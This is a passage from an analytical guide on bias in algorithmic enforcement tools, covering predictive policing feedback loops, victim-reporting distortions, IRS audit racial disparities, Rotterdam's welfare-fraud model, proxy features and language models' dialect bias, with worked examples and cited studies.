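Amnesty's main concern is that police have historically over-policed poor and racialised communities, so stop-and-search and intelligence data over-represent them. Amnesty thinks it "highly likely" that the predictions will repeat that discrimination. It reasonably infers this from the data that goes into the tools, but the inference does not show how much any particular force's predictions over-count a group. Measuring that would take a comparison like the one in Oakland.

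Some of Amnesty's examples show how an imbalance in police data can reach people whom police have never stopped. Essex Police's Knife Crime and Violence Model uses data on people's associates, so if officers stop young men from one community more often, those men's friends and relatives will also appear in the data more often. The model also treats mental health problems and drug use as markers of criminality. Greater Manchester Police's XCalibre database has profiled people on the "perception" that they are involved in gangs, without evidence that they have offended. A developer should not give such an entry the same weight as a recorded offence.

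The National Police Chiefs' Council, which leads on AI for UK police, acknowledged in response that stop and search can have a detrimental impact, "particularly on black people". It defended concentrating resources "in areas with the most reported crime". If the public's reports were a fair sample of crime, a developer could avoid much of the problem by leaving out records of arrests and searches.

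### Why public reports are not a clean substitute

PredPol and the makers of HunchLab responded similarly to the Oakland study, saying that their tools relied on victims' reports, not arrests. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether using victims' reports is enough to avoid bias. They used a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce that asks roughly 10,000 residents whether they have been the victim of a crime and whether they told the police.

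In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of crime, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of victims reported the crime to the police. Usaquén had the highest share of victims, at 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13%. In Kennedy, a larger district, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of them reported the crime. Multiplying these rates by the districts' populations gives Kennedy about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén, but 3.4 times as many who reported.

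The researchers simulated six years of crimes that matched the survey's victimisation rates, then deleted the share that victims in each district would not have reported. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported crimes only. Both were of the type PredPol used, which predicts the crime rate λ at a location (x, y) and time t as

$$\lambda(x,y,t)=\mu(x,y)+\sum_{k:\,t_k<t} g(t-t_k,\;x-x_k,\;y-y_k)$$

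Here μ is the background rate at that location. Each earlier crime k adds an amount g that fades with time and distance, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. If residents report only a fraction q of crimes, the model estimates a rate of roughly qλ, so a low estimate could mean either that a district has little crime or that few people there call the police.

Each day the models marked as hot spots the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime. The model with complete data gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reports gave Usaquén only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, and gave Kennedy 126.1%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, had to have 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A much simpler model, which averaged recent crime counts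 in each square, produced similar errors, so changing the algorithm would not have solved the problem.

When Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate, they got closer to the right number of hot spots per district, but the model often put them in the wrong squares. This happens because reporting rates also vary within a district. Suppose two neighbourhoods in a district each have 100 crimes, and residents report 6 in one and 20 in the other. The district's reporting rate is 13%, and dividing by it gives estimates of 46 and 154 crimes, though each has 100. Correcting this would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

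The crimes in this study are simulated, and the results are for districts, not ethnic groups. It shows that unequal reporting can seriously distort a map, but not who loses out in another city. Developers who guess may get this wrong. In an American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. If those rates held in a city, its files would over-count assaults between Black people even if the police recorded every complaint fairly. Someone reasoning from Black Americans' distrust of the police might have guessed the opposite, because other research suggests that people who view the police less favourably are less likely to report crimes they witness.

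Reporting also varies by offence. In the 2018 US National Crime Victimization Survey, victims had reported 63% of robberies to police but 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. A single correction for all crime would therefore be wrong for both.

Developers should look for the same gap in fairness tests. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses records from Baltimore. It assumes that the police database contains every crime and applies one reporting rate to all neighbourhoods. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption is untrue and that different local reporting rates would affect the results. The Bogotá simulation suggests that the effect could be large.

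### What hit rates reveal

When no survey covers an offence, the authority's own searches can still give a clue to whom the records over-count. Suppose officers search 1,000 people in each of two groups and find something illegal on 100 people in group A and 200 in group B, hit rates of 10% and 20%. The lower hit rate suggests that officers searched group A on weaker evidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap, because its margin of error is about three points either way. With only 50 searches of each group, the margin would be about 14 points, so the same gap could be due to chance.

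As with the benefit claimants, the files could still make group A look worse. If A has 10,000 members and B has 100,000, the police have recorded an offence for 1% of A but only 0.2% of B.

However, officers can apply the same standard to both groups and still get different hit rates. Suppose they search anyone who seems to have at least an 8% chance of carrying something illegal, and their judgments are accurate. Everyone they search has a chance of either 8% or 28%:

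| Chance of a find | Group A: searches | Group A: finds | Group B: searches | Group B: finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 900 | 72 | 400 | 32 |
| 28% | 100 | 28 | 600 | 168 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

The hit rates are again 10% and 20%, but officers treated people with the same risk the same way. Group B's rate is higher only because more of the people searched in that group were far above the threshold. A hit rate is an average over all searches, whereas discrimination depends on the least evidence officers require to search someone in each group.

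The same problem can hide real discrimination. Officers might search members of group A when the chance of a hit is at least 8%, but members of group B only when it is at least 15%. If they search 1,000 people in group A, 400 with an 8% chance and 600 with a 28% chance, the hit rate is 20%. If everyone they search in group B has exactly a 15% chance, the hit rate is 15%. The test would then suggest bias against group B, even though officers hold group A to the harsher standard.

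A developer can reduce the risk of error by comparing hit rates among searches with the same stated reason, in the same area and at the same time of day, and by looking most closely at searches on weak grounds. This helps only if officers state their grounds honestly, and some don't. The test also needs a record of every search that found nothing. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois found that Chicago officers made no record of frisks, so nobody could calculate the hit rate for frisks. Planted evidence also defeats the test, because it makes the search of an innocent person count as a hit.

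### When a difference in the records may be real

A police force may reply that a group appears more often in its files because its members offend more often. That can be true, and the imbalance alone does not disprove it. A developer can check this explanation for some offences but not for others.

Health surveys measure drug use independently of police records. In Oakland, estimated use was roughly equal across racial groups but drug arrests were not, which undercuts the police force's likely defence that arrests reflect differences in use. This result does not extend to drug dealing, let alone robbery.

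For robbery, assault and theft, developers can use surveys of victims, which don't depend on where police patrol. In Bogotá, districts differed more than threefold in how many residents had been victims. An accurate crime map of the city would therefore be uneven, and a developer who forced every district to look the same would introduce a new error. Victims of robbery and assault can often describe the offender too, so a survey can estimate who commits these crimes without relying on arrests. A developer should compare those descriptions with arrests for the same offence, without assuming in advance that the two will differ or agree.

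Such surveys are rarely detailed enough to check a local tool. The US survey covers about 95,000 households, but its published rates are for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, so they cannot show whether a city's police records over-count crime in one neighbourhood. Hospital records can provide some of the missing local detail on serious violence.

Carrying a weapon, undeclared work and false benefit claims usually leave no victim to survey. When a police force or agency says its records of these offences reflect real differences, usually neither it nor its critics can show who is right. Random checks are the main way to find out. Without them, a developer can still look for inconsistencies within the records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a method that uses machine learning to match each area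 with others that have similar crime patterns, so that an auditor can see where reporting diverges. According to the paper, a divergence is not an estimate of missing crime. A developer can use it only to decide which areas' call logs and patrol rosters to examine first.

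## Choosing what the model predicts and what it may see

A developer who knows where the records over-count a group must still choose, before training a model, which recorded outcome it should predict (the label) and which facts about people it may use (the features). Leaving ethnicity out of the features is the more familiar safeguard. But the software that selected American tax returns for audit never received anyone's race, and the choice of label still largely determined which racial group the agency would audit more often.

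### Three questions to ask of a label

Every label in an enforcement record reflects somebody's decision. Before choosing a label for the model to predict, a developer can ask who made that decision, whose cases the label misses, and whether it measures the harm the tool is meant to prevent.

| Label | Who decided | Whose cases it misses | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | Police officers | People whose offences police never saw or chose not to pursue | Police action, including arrests of innocent people |
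| Convicted | Prosecutors and courts | The same people, and those whose cases prosecutors dropped | Offences that someone pursued and could prove |
| Removed from home | The child-protection agency, often with a court | Children whom nobody reported or the agency did not investigate | The agency's response to danger |
| Overclaimed a credit | Tax examiners, under rules set by legislators | People whose returns nobody audited | One kind of lost revenue |

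A conviction requires more proof than an arrest, but it still depends on whom the police arrest. Removal from home measures harm only indirectly, although in the Colorado trial higher scores were associated with more hospital-recorded harm. A developer with access to hospital records could try predicting serious injuries instead, but that label would miss children whose families avoid hospitals.

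The last label in the table has a less obvious flaw. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does most of its audits by post, and if taxpayers don't reply, it generally disallows the tax credit they claimed. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that failing to reply does not prove someone was ineligible, and that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. A model trained on these outcomes would partly predict who replies to the IRS, not just who was ineligible.

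Some labels make the agency's judgment the explicit target. Amsterdam's welfare model predicted "investigation worthiness", according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

### Whom the IRS audits

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. They also had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. The random audits are a good source of labels because they show what mistakes people make when the IRS has no particular reason to suspect them.

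The IRS does not record race, so the researchers had to estimate it. From a taxpayer's first name F, surname S and immediate neighbourhood G, they calculated the probability b that the person is Black:

$$b=\frac{P(F\mid B)\,P(S\mid B)\,P(G\mid B)\,P(B)}{\sum_{j\in\{B,\,N\}}P(F\mid j)\,P(S\mid j)\,P(G\mid j)\,P(j)}$$

Here B stands for Black and N for non-Black. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably untrue. The researchers therefore calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts someone with b = 0.7 as 70% of a Black taxpayer and 30% of a non-Black one. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than non-Black taxpayers with the same b. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates against b and compares its values at b = 0 and b = 1. It overstates the gap if audits become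 more common as b rises among people of the same race. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. They found that both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second method gives a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

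The gap is concentrated among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and number of children. In the main calculation, most of the gap arises because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers. These shares depend on the method of calculation, but the gap among claimants contributes at least 32% in every version.

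An automated system chose about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns without using race, so officials are very unlikely to have caused the racial gap in audits by singling out Black claimants. Differences in underreported tax don't fully explain the gap either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

### Changing the target

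The automated system's stated purpose was to find people who did not qualify for refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Elzayn and colleagues asked what would happen if the IRS looked for all underreported tax instead, whether it came from credits, hidden income or false deductions. They trained one model for each target on the random audits of EITC claimants, using largely the same information as the IRS. They then simulated auditing the 1.45% of claimants with the highest predictions, to match the real audit rate. For comparison, they simulated perfect selection, using the amounts the random audits had found.

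| How the agency selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's real selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The two targets lead to different mistakes being found. Credits depend heavily on children, and about 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 16% of others. The rules probably contribute to this difference, because an unmarried person often can't claim a partner's child, even when helping to support that child, and Black Americans have lower marriage rates. The largest sums, however, come from people, disproportionately non-Black, who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. These sums can be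 larger because the maximum credit limits the size of a false claim but not the amount of income someone can hide.

Switching targets would reverse the racial gap. The model for total underreporting selected other claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants, compared with about twice the rate under perfect selection. An agency would have to examine its model's errors with either target, because the model for the credit target also produced a wider gap than perfect selection would have. One possible reason for that wider gap is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships are more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black.

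The new target would also cost more. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns. These business returns would rise from 3% to 93% of EITC audits, so the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. The average audited claimant would have about $10,200 in underreported tax instead of $6,000, but these are the adjustments auditors would recommend, and the government might not collect the full amounts. With a fixed number of examiners, the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC claimants, at least at first. If the IRS kept the share of audits that go to business returns at today's level, the new target would still reduce the share of Black people among those audited, but by less.

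### What the IRS has done since

In a May 2023 letter, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. The letter, quoted in LA Focus' *Report Finds Blacks Audited Three to Five Times More Than Non-Black Taxpayers*, also said that the IRS was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues" instead of credit overclaims. In September, Werfel (2023) reported that the agency's own research had broadly confirmed the disparity. The IRS promised substantially fewer audits by mail of certain credits, had changed how its scoring used information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways of selecting cases.

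A year later, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) noted the introduction of a new risk-scoring system and progress in filling in missing data about parents, but could not assess whether these changes would reduce the disparity. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some of the older system's risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS judged that system mainly by the share of audits that led to no change, a measure that counts finding even a small error as a success. When it piloted a new model, it measured the revenue gained, which takes the size of the error into account.

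The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the reforms in May 2025. Its report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), confirms that the IRS had cut EITC audits, but the full title adds that "the Process to Mitigate Racial Disparity Needs to Be Defined". The IRS did not yet have results from its efforts, but it agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

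An expensive target has since become harder for the agency to adopt. Its workforce shrank by a quarter in 2025, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The advisory committee had already blamed concern about such overpayments for pushing the IRS towards EITC audits. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. That finding concerns income rather than race, so the racial gap may still have narrowed.

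### Why deleting ethnicity is not enough

How much deletion helps depends on the proxies that remain. Suppose an agency's files cover 500 migrants and 500 other people, and record fraud for 20% of the migrants and 10% of the others. The gap exists only because investigators checked migrants more often. The developer deletes migrant status but keeps a field for whether someone has passed a language exam, which has nothing to do with fraud. 70% of the migrants have not passed, compared with 10% of the others.

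| | Migrants | Others | Recorded fraud | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not passed | 350 | 50 | 75 | 18.75% |
| Passed | 150 | 450 | 75 | 12.5% |

The model now rates anyone who has not passed as 50% riskier than someone who has. The average estimate is 16.9% for migrants and 13.1% for others. Deletion has reduced a false gap of 10 points to just under 4. Adding the person's neighbourhood and number of flatmates could restore much of the gap that deletion removed, because the combination would identify migrants more accurately.

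Deleting characteristics such as race from the data also makes discrimination harder to measure. The researchers had to estimate race from names and addresses because the IRS had no record of it, and the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity recommended that the agency start collecting race data. Where the law allows, a developer can keep ethnicity in a separate file and use it only to test the model. By contrast, the model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used whether someone was a Dutch national as an input.

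### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The most detailed view of proxies inside a working system comes from Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. Investigators called in those near the top, on average about 1,000 people a year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code after long negotiations. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it, without names, in the code behind a file of charts.

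The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated. Investigators had labelled each person "yes fraud" or "no fraud", so there were no labels for anyone they had not checked. The labels also did not distinguish honest mistakes on a form from deliberate cheating. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had selected people through random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A group could therefore look riskier only because of how the city selected people, as in the earlier example of checks based on tip-offs.

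The data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important of the model's 315 features, and being young raised a person's score.

None of the fraud model's features was ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 concerned language. Another 54 came from caseworkers' judgments, according to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), produced with Lighthouse Reports. In the field for general comments, the system recorded 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used in a fraud model.

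Lighthouse Reports counted anyone in the top 10% of scores as flagged and tested the features in two ways. The reporters first compared real people in the data, such as those who had passed the city's Dutch language requirement and those who had not. They then isolated a feature's effect by changing only that feature in copies of the whole dataset, for example making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other.

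| Comparison | Method | How much likelier the first group was to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch, across all language features | Changed copies | 2.2 times |
| Language requirement not passed and passed | Real people | Almost 2 times |
| Parents and non-parents | Real people | Just over 2 times |
| People with and without money problems | Real people | More than 2 times |
| Women and men | Changed copies | 1.25 times |
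| Migrant mother and single Dutch man | Changed copies | More than 5 times |

Small effects add up quickly in the combined profiles. WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man born in the city, who ranked 16,815th. Anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Making him an Arabic speaker without Dutch moved him up 3,396 places. Putting him in a shared flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood added 5,245, and a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects added another 3,290. Together, these details took him past 27,000, though nothing about his finances or honesty had changed. The effect varied between minorities, and Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented among the people with high scores.

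Because the city withheld the individual fraud labels, nobody outside it could check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. The tests therefore show which groups the model scored higher, but not how often it was wrong about each group. The tests also used the training data, which did not resemble the city's welfare recipients as a whole, although tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

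The model's poor accuracy makes the differences harder to justify. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If random checks find violations 21% of the time, about 32 of every 100 checks based on the model would find one, and 68 people would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom the reporters consulted, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly too harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the gain is small for a tool that could lead to home visits in which investigators counted toothbrushes.

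Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had revised the feature selection four times before suspending the model in 2021. It also concluded that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights takes the similar legal view that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin. Amsterdam later limited its model to 15 features, none of them a protected characteristic, but its designers knew that some could still act as proxies.

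### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every available feature and rely on training to filter out the useless ones. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when the label is only a proxy for the outcome the developer cares about, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of that outcome.

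Their main example is a neighbourhood's level of policing. Imagine two neighbourhoods where people behave identically. In each, half the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in the heavily policed neighbourhood, but for only a tenth in the other. Now take people who had no arrest last year:

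| Residents with no arrest last year | Chance of offending this year | Chance of arrest this year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighbourhood | 44% | 22% |
| Lightly policed neighbourhood | 49% | 5% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police are more likely to catch offenders. Among people with clean records, residents of the heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore slightly less likely to offend, but more than four times as likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will rate them as the greater risk if it is given their neighbourhood. If it is given only their records, it will rate both groups the same, which is closer to their actual risk of offending.

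Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the features already in the model and Z the new one. If the model's estimate changes in a straight line with Z, leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as good whenever

$$\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)=-\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)$$

In words, among people who are alike on the other features, Z correlates positively with the recorded label but negatively with the real outcome, or the reverse. A developer can calculate the right-hand side from the agency's data. The left-hand side depends on behaviour that nobody recorded, so the developer has to find outside evidence or make an assumption. If the label differs from the real outcome only by random error unrelated to the features, the usual advice that more information helps still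 holds.

The researchers tried this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, predictions were better without information on whether the arrest took place in such an area. When they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, including that information gave better predictions. The arrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

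Health care provides firmer evidence, because the researchers could compare the label with a direct measure of need. Hospitals had used a commercial tool that predicted future medical costs to choose patients for extra care. White patients tend to have higher medical costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to treatment. Using artificial data that reproduced the patterns in real patient records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For any number of places in the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

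In an enforcement tool, features that mainly record attention from officials, such as the area's level of policing or the number of previous checks, are worth questioning first. A developer who can obtain true outcomes for even a small random sample can test directly whether each feature helps. Otherwise, it makes sense to run the test under a range of assumptions about those outcomes and leave out any feature that helps only under implausible ones.

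### Language models that read case notes

Rotterdam's system reduced a caseworker's comment to a 1 or a 0. An agency can now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the comment itself, summarise the file or draft an officer's report. The model then uses the wording of a statement as input, and that wording can reveal a person's background even with the name and ethnicity removed.

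A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues first drew wide attention to language models' prejudice based on dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans in positive terms when a text mentioned race, but made markedly negative associations when only the dialect suggested it. Training with human feedback had taught the models to avoid open prejudice but had not removed the hidden kind.

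Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China by having them rate texts written in African American English and in standard American English.

| Rating of African American English texts | Models showing this | Statistically significant in | Average difference |
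|---|---|---|---|
| Less professional in tone | 19 of 19 | 19 | −0.774 |
| Less educated writer | 19 of 19 | 19 | −0.688 |
| Less employable writer | 19 of 19 | 14 | −0.305 |
| Less intelligent writer | 16 of 19 | 11 | −0.179 |
| Angrier | 19 of 19 | 9 | +0.153 |

The differences in tone and education are the most consistent. The difference in anger is smaller and less certain, but it may matter more in a police file, where describing someone as angry can influence how the next officer treats them. If the agency later trains a risk model on those files, the description also becomes one of the model's inputs.

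The likely causes lie in how companies build these models. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research showing that filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text, leaving it in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, also tend to give text in the dialect lower scores. A developer who buys a finished model can't easily correct either problem.

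How the agency uses the model can make the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared texts directly, which is a reason not to ask a model which of two claimants seems more suspicious. That study measured stereotypes and did not test their effect on real decisions. The 19-model study also used general rating tasks rather than case files.

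A developer can fill that gap by adapting the Rotterdam reporters' method. People who know the dialect rewrite a set of real, anonymised statements so that each has two versions with the same facts. The developer runs both versions through the model and compares the summaries, risk ratings and draft reports. Only the language differs between the versions, so any consistent difference in the results must come from it.

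## Correcting for data that the tool's own decisions produce

Even with a sensible label and well-chosen features, a tool can go wrong once its own decisions start to shape the records. In the earlier example with 20,000 claimants, this feedback loop kept the imbalance between the two groups constant from year to year. Under other conditions, the imbalance grows until every check goes to one place.

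### Two areas and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues model the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in A and each black ball for one in B. Every morning the police draw a ball, send the officer to the area it stands for and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Patrols are split correctly if each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

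Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The correct split is half and half, but nothing pushes the urn towards it. A's share of the balls, x, settles at a random value:

$$x \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n_A,\,n_B)$$

n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The mean of this distribution is n_A/(n_A + n_B), A's share of the starting records. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With many starting records, the result is more predictable but no better. If the police start with 800 incidents from A and 200 from B because they used to patrol A four times as often, A will very probably receive between 77% and 83% of patrols indefinitely.

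Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, B gets about 52% of the new ones. The officer then goes to B more often, which gives B a still larger share. In general, A's share of the new balls is

$$\frac{0.10\,x}{0.10\,x+0.11\,(1-x)}$$

This is always smaller than x, unless x is 0 or 1. A's share therefore keeps shrinking, and in the end every patrol goes to B, even though B has only slightly more crime.

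This can take a very long time, though. If A and B have crime rates of 10% and 11% and start with equally large files, B's file would have to grow to about 31 billion times its starting size before B received 90% of patrols. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, it would have to grow to only 81 times its starting size. The drift is also much faster in tools that discard old records, because the starting balance no longer slows it. So the 10% and 11% case proves that the urn never corrects itself, but it doesn't mean that a real police force would soon abandon area A.

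### Adding crimes that the public reports

Residents' reports add balls for both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. Suppose the officer finds crimes at rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, residents report them at the same rates, and the tool gives found and reported crimes equal weight, one half each. On an average day the urn then gains these fractions of a ball:

| Where the officer goes | Added for A | Added for B |
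|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 found + 0.05 reported | 0.10 reported |
| B | 0.05 reported | 0.10 found + 0.10 reported |

If the officer spends a share x of days in A, the urn gains 0.05 + 0.05x balls a day for A, out of 0.25 − 0.05x in total. The split stops moving when A's share of the new balls equals x:

$$\frac{0.05+0.05x}{0.25-0.05x}=x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^2-4x+1=0$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, so A gets about 27% of the patrols. It should get 33%, because it has a third of the crime. Without the public's reports, it would eventually have got none.

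Reports therefore stop the runaway feedback but leave an error. Ensign and colleagues note that the error is negligible if the tool gives discovered incidents very little weight, or if the areas have similar crime rates, though prediction is then of little use. The error is also small when nearly all the crime is in one area. All of this assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime, which was not the case in Bogotá.

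### The repair and the assumption behind it

To measure this effect with real records, Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on the Oakland drug data, treating Lum and Isaac's survey-based estimates as the true rates. The area with the most records had 609 incidents, the next had 379, and an area chosen at random had 7. The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

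Between the two busiest areas, the correct share of patrols for the busiest was 56.7%. Using only discovered incidents, the model eventually sent it 100%. It did the same when the choice was between the busiest area and the randomly chosen one, where the correct share was 61%. Adding public reports helps a lot. If reported and discovered incidents get equal weight, the formula for the mixed case gives the busiest area about 60% in the first comparison, instead of 56.7%.

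The repair adds one step. Whenever the officer finds a crime, the police draw another ball, and they record the crime only if that ball has the other colour. In effect, they discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often patrols go to the area. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 patrol days, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B:

| | Patrol days | Crimes found | Share discarded | Crimes kept |
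|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 900 | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| Area B | 100 | 11 | 10% | 9.9 |

Before the repair, A appears to have eight times as much crime as B. The repair changes the ratio to 10 to 11, which is correct. If the files also contain public reports, the police should filter only the discovered incidents, because patrols did not determine which crimes residents reported.

In the Oakland simulations, the repaired urn settled close to the correct shares. The researchers also tried the filter on PredPol's algorithm, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The results had fluctuated wildly from one run to the next without the filter, but with it they fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. The filter changes only the algorithm's input, so a police force could use it with a commercial product without seeing the vendor's code. The force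 would need to have logged how likely the tool was to send a patrol to each area.

A developer can avoid discarding 81 of the 90 crimes found in A by dividing each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since the 1950s. It fails for an area that never gets a patrol, because the area's count and its share of patrols are both zero.

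Both versions assume that an officer who goes to an area finds crime there at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, but officers search people more readily in A, so they find something on 10% of days there and on 5% of days in B. The repaired tool will send two-thirds of patrols to A, because it corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for how readily they search people there. A developer who uses the filter therefore still has to check for over-searching.

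### A simulation of Baltimore

The urn model has only two areas and a fixed amount of crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* used real crime records and neighbourhoods in Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. One kind of map used a month of records, and another used a longer history, starting with a year.

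The researchers simulated 300 days starting on 1 January 2019 in eight settings. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or aggravated assault only), and whether the public reported 40% of crimes or none. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. Each day's detected and reported crimes helped determine where officers went the next day.

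PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average share of police in five of them. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the long-history map. Because the algorithm started out fairer than the maps, a short pilot could have made it look better than it was.

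To the researchers' surprise, when PredPol's algorithm used all crime records in the simulation, eight of the ten neighbourhoods it most often over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. "Over-policed" here means that a neighbourhood had a larger share of police than of recorded crime. But with assault records, nine of the ten most often over-policed neighbourhoods were Black, and the hot-spot maps over-policed mostly Black neighbourhoods even with all crime records. Black neighbourhoods also received more police on average in most of the simulations.

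This measure is also weaker because the simulation assumes that the police database contains every crime. If Baltimore's records over-count crime in Black neighbourhoods, heavy patrols there will look proportionate, and the same number of officers in a White neighbourhood will look excessive. The simulation is good evidence that the direction of the bias depends on the algorithm and the type of crime, but weaker evidence about which residents police would really watch too much.

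### A field trial in Los Angeles

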